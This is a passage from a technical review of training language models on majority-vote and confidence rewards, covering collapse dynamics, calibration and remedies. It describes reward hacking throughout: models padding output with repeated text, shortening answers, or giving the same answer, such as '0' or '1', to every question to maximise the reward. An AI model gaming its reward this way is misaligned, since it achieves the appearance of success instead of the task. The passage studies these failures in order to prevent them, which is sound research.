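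The untrained model got about 13% of its answers right, so a reward that was always 0 would have taught it nothing and still been correct about 87% of the time, not far below the 92% reported. When the label is wrong, only wrong answers get a reward of 1, and any right answer in the group gets 0. Lucky hits limit the damage from wrong labels, but they can't explain how a model learns to solve problems on which its majority answer was wrong.

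Some of the gain may come from shorter solutions rather than better mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only the easiest MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while the average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Solutions were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have run out of space before it gave an answer. On the hardest problems, the gain was much smaller, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

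### How wrong votes can still help

The rest of the explanation is that problems share parameters, so an update for one problem changes the answers to others. He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, choosing problems where the solution with the highest certainty reward was usually wrong. The model's answers to two unseen problems still went from wrong to right. Training had corrected the same two problems in the 25-problem experiment, so the model's most confident solutions to them were already usually right. Sharpening can therefore spread from one problem to another, but two such favourable cases can't show how often it helps.

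In a larger test, He et al. used the majority vote itself as the label. They trained on 32 problems for which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. One or two labels were right at a few early steps, and none were after 100 steps. Accuracy on two separate competition tests still improved.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, investigated why this can happen. They computed the gradient for each sampled answer, then compared the update from majority votes with the update the true answers would have produced. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it, so a wrong label has little effect on its own problem. The harm depends on whether the errors across the batch push the model in a common direction, and in the five models studied they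 mostly cancelled out. In one batch of 256 problems, 76 had a wrong majority, and the combined update was still expected to raise accuracy on 82% of those 76.

They also deliberately corrupted true labels. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the direction of the average update unchanged. Flipping the same fraction by a rule based on response length lowered the cosine between the corrupted and true updates to about 0.29 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). When the length rule flipped about 30%, the cosine became slightly negative. So wrong votes do little harm when they are one-off mistakes, but averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the model makes in the same way on many problems.

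The effect carried over to problems outside the training set. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 updates, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. This contradicts the theorem's assumption that the majority answer never changes, though not its account of an isolated problem. The training runs were short and used only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so other models may benefit less.

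### From early gains to collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained for longer, using three sets of mathematics problems, and tested the model on competition problems outside those sets. With each training set, accuracy peaked at about double its level before training. With two of the sets, training with majority-vote answers essentially matched the peak accuracy of training with true answers. With the third and hardest, a set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, it did about as well at first and reached about 75% of the final accuracy obtained with true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while accuracy from training with true answers kept improving.

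The fall coincided with a sudden jump in the majority-vote reward and in the KL divergence from the original model. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that, after 846 updates on science questions, could still do the calculations but no longer gave the results as its final answers. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it wrote down the right formula. It gave 0 as the final answer to both questions and received the full reward because all its samples did the same.

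This is a different degenerate fixed point from the one in the theorem. There, the model settles on its majority answer to each problem separately, so its answers can differ between problems. But a model that gives the same answer to every problem also agrees with itself perfectly. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on a consistent answer to each of nearly all the problems without losing accuracy. Once its samples agreed, the updates had almost nothing left to reinforce. Which outcome occurs depends partly on the number of training problems.

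The outcome also depends on whether the labels change during training. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on stored majority votes from a frozen copy of the original model. Training stayed stable and reached accuracy similar to that of training on live votes, which are taken from the model as it trains. Giving the same answer to every question earns little reward with stored labels because that answer rarely matches them. Fixed labels may have a drawback, though. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen original were nearly as accurate as live ones but delivered far less of the update that true answers would have produced.

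### What the reward can and can't teach

The majority-vote reward mainly teaches a model to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise have reached by voting. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, 20 updates raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training with true answers. The accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose much less, from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with true answers raised it to 84.5%. So the reward can teach a little more than consistency, probably because good habits learned on some problems carry over to others.

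Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently. Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong majority answer with a large share of the votes looks just as reliable as a right one, and in general you need outside information to tell them apart. Mistakes that recur across many problems, such as widespread misconceptions, are also the least likely to cancel out in a batch.

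Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself doesn't teach it to report its uncertainty, and it removes evidence of that uncertainty. Before training, someone can ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. After enough training, nearly all the answers agree, whether they are right or wrong, so agreement no longer helps identify the wrong ones.

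## What happens when the reward is the model's own confidence?

A certainty reward scores each solution by the probabilities the model assigned while writing it. Unlike a majority vote, it doesn't require several samples or a final answer that a program can extract and count, so developers can also use it for tasks such as programming, where two good solutions rarely match word for word.

### Five ways to measure certainty

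He et al. list five certainty rewards. In the table, a response consists of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, and p_t is the model's distribution over the next token at position t. The vocabulary has V tokens, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives each token probability 1/V. Logarithms are natural.

| Reward | Formula | What maximises it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σ_t KL(U‖p_t), which equals −log V − (1/nV) Σ_t Σ_v log p_t(v) | Nothing: it grows without limit as the model rules out more of the vocabulary |
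| Token entropy | −(1/n) Σ_t H(p_t) | Certainty about every next token (reward 0) |
| Average log-probability | (1/n) Σ_t log p_t(y_t) | Certainty about every token written (reward 0) |
| Whole-sequence probability | Π_t p_t(y_t) | The same (reward 1), but every uncertain token lowers the product |
| Gap between the top two tokens | Largest minus second-largest probability, averaged over the final answer | Certainty about the final answer, whatever came before it (reward 1) |

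None of the reward formulas includes the right answer, so a model can earn the maximum reward with any text it predicts with complete certainty, whether the text is true or false.

Self-certainty depends more on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens than on how much it gives to the most likely one. In a vocabulary of four tokens, if one has probability 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, self-certainty is 2.08. If two tokens have just under 0.5 each and the other two have 0.0001 each, it is 3.57, even though the top two tokens are equally likely. A more probable response therefore doesn't always have higher self-certainty, so He and colleagues' argument that training sharpens existing preferences has to be examined separately for this reward.

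*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that rewarding self-certainty, low token entropy or average log-probability reduces the entropy of the model's outputs. The three rewards differ in the shortcuts a model can use to increase them.

### Short answers and repeated text

A response of five tokens with probability 0.9 each has a whole-sequence probability of 0.59. A response of fifty tokens with probability 0.98 each has a whole-sequence probability of only 0.36, even though the model was more confident in each token. Whole-sequence probability therefore favours short responses, and a chain of reasoning hundreds of tokens long will rarely score as high as a short one.

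Averaging removes this bias but lets the model raise its reward by padding. Ten tokens with probability 0.5 have an average log-probability of −0.69. If the model then repeats a phrase for ninety tokens at 0.99 each, the average rises to about −0.08, even though the first ten tokens haven't changed. Average token entropy has the same weakness.

These shortcuts explain the shortened and padded answers described earlier, which appeared when He and colleagues compared four of these certainty rewards (all but the top-two gap) with majority voting. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for one pass through about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 64 problems per update, and tuned each method separately. The reward based on whole-sequence probability made answers shorter, while those based on average token entropy and average log-probability made them repetitive. With self-certainty and majority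 voting, accuracy declined more gradually, and the model did not collapse within the run.

Zhao and colleagues saw similar failures in other models. When the reward was the log-probability of the whole answer, Qwen2.5-3B's answers quickly became shorter and less accurate. When it was the average log-probability, Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers became too long. Qwen2.5-1.5B already tended to repeat itself, and after a few updates with an entropy reward it produced the same character for every prompt.

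Summing certainty over tokens instead of averaging it can therefore reverse the length bias, and papers use the same name for both versions. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, summed the log-probabilities or negative entropies of all tokens, so an extra token could never raise the reward. They also used a validation set to decide when to stop training, which may have ended their runs before the bias did much damage.

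Self-certainty is more robust than the other certainty rewards, but training on it can still collapse. This happened almost immediately when Zhao and colleagues first applied their method to a 7-billion-parameter model. Training strengthened the model's existing tendency to solve the given problem and then go on to an unrelated one. Training became stable after the researchers simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more solutions per problem.

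Lu, Yang and colleagues trained three models on MATH, a set of competition problems, with self-certainty as the reward (*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, 2026). All three improved early and then declined. In two of them, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on validation problems fell to zero while self-certainty rose. Zhao and colleagues had trained the same Llama model on the same problems and seen steady improvement, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the training settings.

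Lu and colleagues suspected that averaging certainty over a whole response lost too much information. They ranked the tokens of each response by certainty and tried rewarding certainty in only one part of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave fast gains that later disappeared, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement. Their method compares responses at several points in the ranking and rewards a response only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Padding is less useful under this rule because adding easy tokens doesn't make the hardest ones any more certain.

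With this rule, Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on twelve tests rose from 39.2% to 45.3% by the end of training, compared with 43.5% for the best checkpoint from ordinary self-certainty training. But on the Llama model, the new method reached 26.2%, below the 27.1% that majority voting reached at its best checkpoint.

### What the early gains consist of

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 MATH training problems. The table compares training on self-certainty with training on the true answers, by percentage of correct answers. GSM8K contains school word problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks.

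| Test | Before training | Self-certainty | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| MATH-500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Most of the gain in math came very early. After ten updates, the self-certainty model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on the MATH problems, slightly better than at the end of training.

Some of this gain came from learning to follow the prompt. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K before self-certainty training, because it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, and 71.1% afterward. Nonsense probably had low self-certainty, so training removed it and exposed abilities the model already had, since the model could hardly have learned arithmetic from its own confidence. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B stayed near zero under the same training, probably because it had seen too little of the chat format.

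Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation more directly. They trained three base models (models without instruction training) using three certainty rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell, sometimes to below its starting level. Most of the early improvement came from following instructions better, and only a little came from better reasoning.

Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little or got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to these models' lower entropy, which leaves less uncertainty for training to reduce. They also found that training made words such as "but", "wait" and "because" rarer. A model is often uncertain at these words, which it uses to question or explain a step, so rewarding certainty may discourage useful reasoning.

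Rewarding certainty also helps only when a model's certain answers tend to be correct. Agarwal and colleagues raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 43.8% to 70.8% with a token-entropy reward, close to the 71.8% and 73.0% they obtained with two methods that used true answers. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose only from 40.6% to 41.0%, compared with 52.0% when true answers were used. On a test of predicting individual people's values, where a model's confidence is only weakly related to its correctness, certainty rewards made almost no difference.

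The size of the Qwen gain is disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on training with unusual rewards, including three about confidence. In most of the seven, the reported scores before training were well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mathematics model that Agarwal and colleagues trained, scored about 64% on MATH-500 in other published evaluations without their training. From that baseline, their gain would be about 7 percentage points instead of 27. Better prompts and answer extraction might have produced much of the rest without any training.

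Other results suggest that the gain doesn't come only from evaluation format. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports improvements in mathematics, logic and programming after about ten updates on a single unlabelled example. A 7-billion-parameter model was pretrained for the study on data free of the test questions, to rule out leakage. The training made already likely tokens even likelier, as sharpening would.

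But such gains may not require higher certainty. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang describes an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solely to increase entropy improved its MATH-500 performance by 27.4%. If raising and lowering entropy both help, part of the gain must have some other cause, such as a change in how the model presents its answers.

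Random rewards have given mixed results. They badly damaged Qwen2.5-3B in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that self-certainty carried useful information there. But Chandak and colleagues cite a study in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 28.8 points for rewards based on true answers.

The training algorithm may be part of the reason. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested several policy gradient methods on a choice between two equally good options. Plain REINFORCE correctly favoured neither. GRPO, which Zhao and colleagues used, made whichever option was more likely at the start even more likely. GRPO may therefore sharpen a model even when the reward contains no information.

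### Why self-training need not sharpen

A developer can train a model on its own answers instead of rewarding its confidence. If these answers are exact samples from the model's distribution, the average update is zero.

Training on a sampled output y moves the parameters θ in the direction that raises log p_θ(y), which is ∇ log p_θ(y). Its average over the model's own outputs is

Σ p_θ(y) ∇ log p_θ(y) = Σ ∇p_θ(y) = ∇ Σ p_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0.

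The first equality holds because ∇ log p is ∇p divided by p. The last two hold because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero.

If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7, a sampled "yes" raises the log-odds by 0.3 units and a sampled "no" lowers them by 0.7, so the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The changes also cancel at every other probability, so every state is a neutral fixed point on average, as when the target in the one-number model was p itself. Random samples still move the model a little.

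A certainty reward breaks this balance by giving some samples more weight than others. Suppose the model answers yes with probability p and no otherwise. If the reward is the log-probability of the sampled answer, the average push on the log-odds of yes is p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)). If the reward is the probability itself, the average push is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), the same as for a majority vote among three samples. Both rewards move the model towards whichever answer is already more likely.

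Token entropy and self-certainty work less directly. Their value at any position is the same whichever token the model then samples. Because a policy gradient treats the reward as a constant, certainty at that position doesn't affect which token is reinforced there. Apart from effects on length, only certainty at later positions does. The model therefore learns to produce text whose continuation it can predict with confidence, and repeated text is very predictable.

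### How self-training changes confidence

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured what happens when self-training departs from exact sampling. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 factual questions and then trained for two passes on its own answers, without being told which were right. The researchers ran the main versions of the experiment three times each and tested every model on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

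They separated two properties of confidence:

- **Temperature** is the overall level of confidence. Dividing a model's raw scores by a number above 1 before turning them into probabilities makes it less confident.
- **Discrimination** has the same meaning as before. The researchers measured it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

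The original model was right 57.3% of the time, but its average confidence was 96.3%, so anything that made it less confident would have looked like an improvement in calibration. Sumit and colleagues therefore used labelled questions to find a temperature that calibrated the original model, kept that temperature fixed, and measured how far later models drifted from calibration. A drift of +0.05 means average confidence exceeds accuracy by 5 percentage points.

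After five rounds, accuracy was 56.7% and AUROC had moved from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within the noise. Overall confidence had risen by 0.049. Accuracy also fell from 86.7% to 80.0% among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, which are the ones a user would trust most.

Entropy on the model's own answers fell by 60% over four rounds. Sumit and colleagues traced this to two features of the training loop:

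- **Repeated fitting:** after the first pass, the stored answer is no longer a fresh sample from the current model. In the extreme case, a model that fits one sampled answer perfectly becomes certain of it, even if it had been only 70% likely to give it.
- **Truncated sampling:** the model chose only among the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. A token with probability 0.96 was therefore always chosen, as if it were certain. This applied to 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds.

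The standard loop preserved an average of 79.5% of the entropy per round. Exact sampling raised this to 85.6%, and a single pass raised it to 94.4%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later. This agrees with the zero-gradient argument, although the researchers ran the combined version only once. The combined version also left the model underconfident on the multiple-choice questions, with a drift of −0.073, so stable entropy on one kind of output doesn't guarantee stable confidence on another.

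### What the remedies did

Sumit and colleagues then tested methods meant to prevent collapse or overconfidence. Truncated cross-entropy skips tokens the model already gives a probability above 0.9. An entropy bonus rewards less concentrated predictions. The focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. The table shows results after five rounds, averaged over three runs. The original model had an AUROC of 0.711 and was right on 86.7% of the fifth of its answers it was most confident in.

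| Version of the loop | Confidence drift | AUROC | Accuracy on most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.049 | 0.704 | 80.0% |
| One pass instead of two | −0.017 | 0.727 | 84.4% |
| Two passes over half the answers | −0.003 | 0.721 | 81.7% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 83.1% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 83.1% |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 90.8% |
| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 88.3% |
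| Reference answers for half the questions | −0.190 | 0.720 | 88.1% |

Training for a single pass, using truncated cross-entropy or adding an entropy bonus kept confidence near its calibrated level but didn't clearly improve AUROC. Using the focal loss or two samples per question improved AUROC but made the model underconfident. Some of the focal loss's benefit may come from training less, since three runs didn't clearly distinguish it from training on half the answers. Supplying reference answers, a standard defence against collapse, produced the largest drift in the table.

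Other remedies had only one run each. Label smoothing, which moves some target probability to other tokens, led to a drift of −0.193 without improving AUROC. Four exact samples per question overshot further than two, with a drift of −0.129. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers gave a drift of +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. Selecting the more confident half is the closest method in the study to a certainty reward, since it also favours outputs the model is already sure of.

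Sumit and colleagues reversed much of the drift without new labels. In each round, they chose the temperature that gave the model the same average entropy on the test questions as the calibrated original. For the focal loss, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.147 to 0.094, almost as low as the 0.091 they achieved with labels. The focal-loss model's AUROC after this correction was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop. The method still depends on outside information because the original calibration used labels.

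These effects are small, and the comparison of remedies covers one small model and one type of question. The loop had no reward, so it doesn't show directly how certainty rewards affect calibration. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated right from wrong solutions better after training with certainty rewards than after training on true answers, but it was also higher overall. Certainty rewards may therefore improve discrimination for a time while also making the model more confident in its mistakes.

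In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) studied a broader form of self-training. They repeatedly continued the pretraining of OLMo-2 models on text the models had written, varying the prompts and filters. At every model size, simple recursive training failed to improve either task performance or perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text). They conclude that collapse is inherent in this procedure and that successful self-improvement depends on information people build into the process.

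The zero-gradient result helps explain the lack of improvement, since training a model on exact samples from itself doesn't, on average, push it in any direction. But the result doesn't make collapse inevitable, and Sumit and colleagues' run, in which entropy stayed flat, suggests that at least the sharpening can be avoided. Random errors can still accumulate over many rounds, because nothing in the model's own samples corrects them.

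## Why does collapse depend on how many problems are trained on, and can it be prevented?

With a majority-vote reward, training on more problems can make a model less reliable. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random sets of 32 to 16,384 mathematics problems, giving every run 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems. With 512 or more, the reward kept rising while the majority answer stopped matching the correct one. They repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds and found the same difference each time.

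The theory that treats each problem in isolation can't explain why collapse depends on the number of problems, because in that theory the model settles on its majority answer to each problem regardless of how many others it is learning.

### Local overfitting

He et al. suggest that a model can become certain of its answers to 32 problems through small, local changes to its parameters, much as it might memorise 32 isolated facts, whereas hundreds of problems would require changes that affect its behaviour everywhere. As evidence, they measured the KL divergence from the original model on the training problems. After 600 updates, it was 0.057 for the set of 32 and about twice that for the set of 512. These figures are probably averages per token, because raising one answer's probability from 0.6 to 1 would produce a KL divergence of at least log(1/0.6), or 0.51, over the whole response.

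The measurements fit the explanation but don't establish it. A factor of two is modest, and the larger divergence could result from collapse rather than cause it. Local overfitting also doesn't explain why a collapsing model gives the same answer to unrelated problems, or why the change comes somewhere between 128 and 512 training problems.

### A race between separate answers and a shared bias

Peize Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* offers an explanation for why collapse depends on the number of problems, which also bears on whether it can be prevented. Some parameter changes shift all of a network's answers in the same direction, for example by making one number more likely whatever the question. Every problem contributes to the training signal for such a shared bias, whereas a parameter that affects only one of N problems gets its signal from that problem alone, or 1/N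 of the total.

Ding's model has N yes-or-no problems. The log-odds of "yes" on problem i are z_i = u_i + λv, where u_i belongs to that problem, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared influence. As before, the average push on a single problem with three samples is F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of "yes". With learning rate η, one update changes z_i on average by

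(η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² × (the average of F over all problems).

The first term makes the model surer of its own answer to problem i. The second comes from the shared parameter and doesn't shrink as N grows.

Suppose the model leans towards "yes" on half the problems, with log-odds a, and towards "no" on the other half, with log-odds −a. The problems' pushes on the shared parameter cancel, so each problem sharpens separately. Now suppose sampling noise shifts all the log-odds towards "yes" by a small amount w. The pushes no longer cancel, and their average becomes F′(a)w, where F′ is the slope of F. The shift therefore grows at the rate ηλ²F′(a) as long as the slope is positive, which is when a is below z* = ln(2 + √3), about 1.32, or equivalently when p is between 0.21 and 0.79. When a is above z*, the shift shrinks.

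The outcome depends on which happens first. The confidence a rises at the rate (η/N)F(a), so with more problems it takes longer to reach z*, and the shift has more time to grow. Dividing one rate by the other removes time from the calculation:

d(ln w)/da = λ²N F′(a)/F(a).

Integrating from the initial confidence a to z* shows that ln w increases by λ²N ln[F*/F(a)], where F* = F(z*) ≈ 0.096. If the shift starts at size δ, it must grow by a factor of roughly 1/δ to flip the problems that lean the other way. This gives the critical number of problems:

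N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]).

For a = 0.5, the model gives its preferred answer with probability 0.62, F(a) is about 0.058, and ln[F*/F(a)] is 0.514. With λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, N_c = 4.61/(0.04 × 0.514), or about 224. Doubling λ lowers N_c to 56, while making the initial shift ten times smaller raises it only to 336. The formula is approximate, and solving the same equations exactly, without noise, gives about 175 because the shift can flip the other problems before it reaches a full unit of log-odds.

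The theory also fits an experiment with a fixed number of updates, like that of He and colleagues. Over 600 updates, their model trained on each problem 600 times when there were 32 problems, about 38 times when there were 512, and about once when there were 16,384. A shared bias had 600 updates to grow in every run.

### Tests of the theory

Ding first simulated the model with random sampling and real majority votes. As λ rose from 0.035 to 0.28, the critical number fell from 5,750 to 60, close to the predicted inverse-square relationship. At λ = 0.2 it was about 100, lower than in the worked example because sampling noise acted like an initial shift larger than 0.01. In runs that collapsed, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. When all problems started with confidence above z*, no answer flipped, even with ten times as much training.

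In the simulations, generalisation could also protect a model from collapse. When sharpening the model's answer to one problem also made it surer of its existing answers to the others, the problems left the uncertain range sooner. When this effect was strong enough, no run collapsed, even with 32,768 problems.

Ding then trained small Transformers, the type of network used for language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, the networks learned only from their own majority votes. In one version, Ding subtracted the network's output for the same digits with the two halves swapped, which cancelled any shift common to all answers. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed, but 335 of 336 did when Ding added a strong shared bias back. Without the subtraction, collapse again depended on the number of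 problems. One network collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more.

These results are strong evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, but the theory was poor at predicting which networks would collapse. Ding measured the couplings in each network before vote training and used them to simulate the outcome. The predictions were right for 71% of the 154 combinations of network, settings and set size, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse. The simulations ranked runs by risk fairly well but underestimated the risk overall. Their average predicted chance of collapse was 46%, while 71% of runs collapsed. For one confident network, the theory predicted almost no growth of a shared bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

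One reason is that training changes the couplings. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass through the data. The couplings changed much less in the ordinary networks, so the unexpected collapses there must have another cause. Until the theory can explain those collapses, N_c isn't a safe limit for a real model.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a pretrained language model, which Ding didn't do, and observed the kind of bias the theory describes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on 7,500 mathematics problems, and it ended up answering "1" to nearly all of them. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose right answer is 1.

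### Small sets and test-time training

The simplest remedy is to train on few problems, so that the model settles on each answer before a shared bias can grow. This suits test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without their solutions. When He et al. trained a model this way on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and stayed up, both on those problems and on AIME 2024, which the model hadn't trained on. With the same batch size but about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose and then fell, as usual.

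A model can avoid collapse and still give wrong answers. Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on questions from five mathematics tests using majority votes. Averaged over the tests, the accuracy of single answers rose from 27.6% to 33.2%, but the chance that at least one of several attempts was right fell from 46.3% to 37.0%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, for example, the model solved seven at least once in 16 attempts before training. Afterwards it solved only two of them, both on every attempt. Its average accuracy barely changed, from 6.9% to 6.7%, but it no longer gave occasional right answers to the other five.

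### Frozen and slowly updated labels

A developer who needs a larger set of problems can take the votes from a frozen copy of the model. Ding's two-answer model offers an explanation for why Shafayat and colleagues' training was stable with this method. With live votes, a common shift w changes the average push by F′(a)w, which is 0.096w at a = 0.5. If each label is instead fixed at the answer that was initially more likely, the shift can't change the labels that reinforce it, and the change in the average push is −F(a)w, or −0.058w. The coefficient is negative at every level of confidence above zero, so the shift shrinks from the start.

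A frozen copy's labels never improve. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a slowly updated copy instead. At each step, the copy's parameters moved a small fraction of the way towards those of the model being trained. This fraction started at about 1% and fell towards zero. Training stayed stable on both the MATH problems and about 14,000 DAPO problems, while training with ordinary majority voting collapsed on both.

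They also tested training on agreement across rephrasings. Another language model reworded each question, and the majority answer to one version became the label for the other. Training was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on DAPO.

| Source of the labels | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base, AMC | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC |
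|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 20.9 | 39.2 | 10.5 |
| Live votes | 78.6 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 17.6 |
| Votes on a rephrasing | 78.4 | 51.2 | 46.0 | 20.9 |
| Frozen copy | 78.0 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 17.9 |
| Slowly updated copy | 80.6 | 54.4 | 49.8 | 19.7 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 61.8 | 49.4 | 25.9 |

The slowly updated copy did better than the frozen one in all four columns. However, if the model answers "1" to everything, a slowly updated copy will eventually do the same, so slow updating delays this outcome without ruling it out. The schedule helps because the copy hardly changes by the end of training.

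Rephrasing doesn't remove the shared bias either. A preference for the answer "1" affects both versions of a question, so the model can still answer "1" to both. When Ye and colleagues trained with this method for ten passes through their data, the model became more and more uncertain instead of settling on one answer.

A stable source of labels may still be wrong. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on a trained model's error, and the part of that limit due to systematically wrong labels need not shrink as the training set grows. One response is to give no positive label when the vote is weak. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that the common practice of dividing rewards by their standard deviation makes weak majorities especially influential. If a fraction f of the samples gives the winning answer, each of them gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f), which is 0.33 when nine in ten agree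 and 2.6 when only one in eight do. Skipping weak votes should also slow the growth of a shared bias, because the problems on which the model is undecided are the ones that amplify it. Another response is to check the vote with outside tools. This matters most on hard problems, where *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply.

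### Blocking changes to the final answer

Ye and colleagues still used live votes to determine the reward, but they updated the model only on the reasoning in each solution, not on the final answer that follows it. Training therefore can't directly make "1" a more likely final answer.

This prevented collapse during ten passes through the data, and removing the block brought collapse back. Training also stayed stable when the final answer received a quarter of the usual update, but it declined gradually at one half and collapsed quickly at three quarters. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the full method, which also uses a graded reward and extra votes, averaged 35.2% on nine tests. The best checkpoint from majority voting averaged 32.6%, and training on true answers averaged 35.6%.

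Ye and colleagues also offer a proof that the block prevents collapse, but it is less conclusive than the experiments. Reasoning and answers share parameters, so updates to the reasoning can still change the final answer indirectly. The proof also assumes that the KL penalty outweighs any gain from making the reasoning uniform, which is true only if the penalty is strong enough.

### KL penalties, batch sizes and starting models

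In He and colleagues' tests, the KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training less steady. In Ding's two-answer model with a = 0.5, a KL penalty stops a common shift from growing at first only if β exceeds about 0.41, roughly 80 times the value He and colleagues used. Such a strong penalty would also restrict useful sharpening. Ye and colleagues give another reason why the penalty is weak. It adds up over all the tokens of a solution, so changing only the few tokens of the final answer adds little to the penalty. In their majority-vote runs, the KL divergence rose sharply on those tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning.

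Larger batches reduce the random noise that starts a shared shift, but they have little effect on its growth. In Ding's simulations, a batch 16 times larger raised the critical number only from 355 to 765. He et al. instead varied how many updates the model made from one batch of 64 problems before writing new solutions. Training was most stable with one update per batch, and it collapsed within 20 batches when the model made 64 updates, each based on a single problem. This may be partly because the model changed more per batch, but the later updates also relied on votes from an outdated version of the model.

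Taking more samples per problem raised the critical number in Ding's simulations but sped up collapse in He and colleagues' runs. In those runs, training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted the full pass through the data with eight or fewer. The two results may be compatible, because Ding adjusted the step size to keep the updates similar in strength. When He and colleagues combined their most stable settings, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

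According to the theory, models that start out confident should be less prone to collapse, because their problems start outside the range in which a shared bias grows. He et al. found some support for this. When they trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on majority votes, its rewards had almost stopped matching the true ones by step 200. For a related model that had already been trained on worked solutions and started with lower entropy, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout. In Llama models, however, similar prior training only delayed collapse.

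Model size is a less reliable predictor of collapse. In He and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer before collapsing than Qwen3-4B-Base. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base avoided early collapse but declined later.

### Rewarding varied answers

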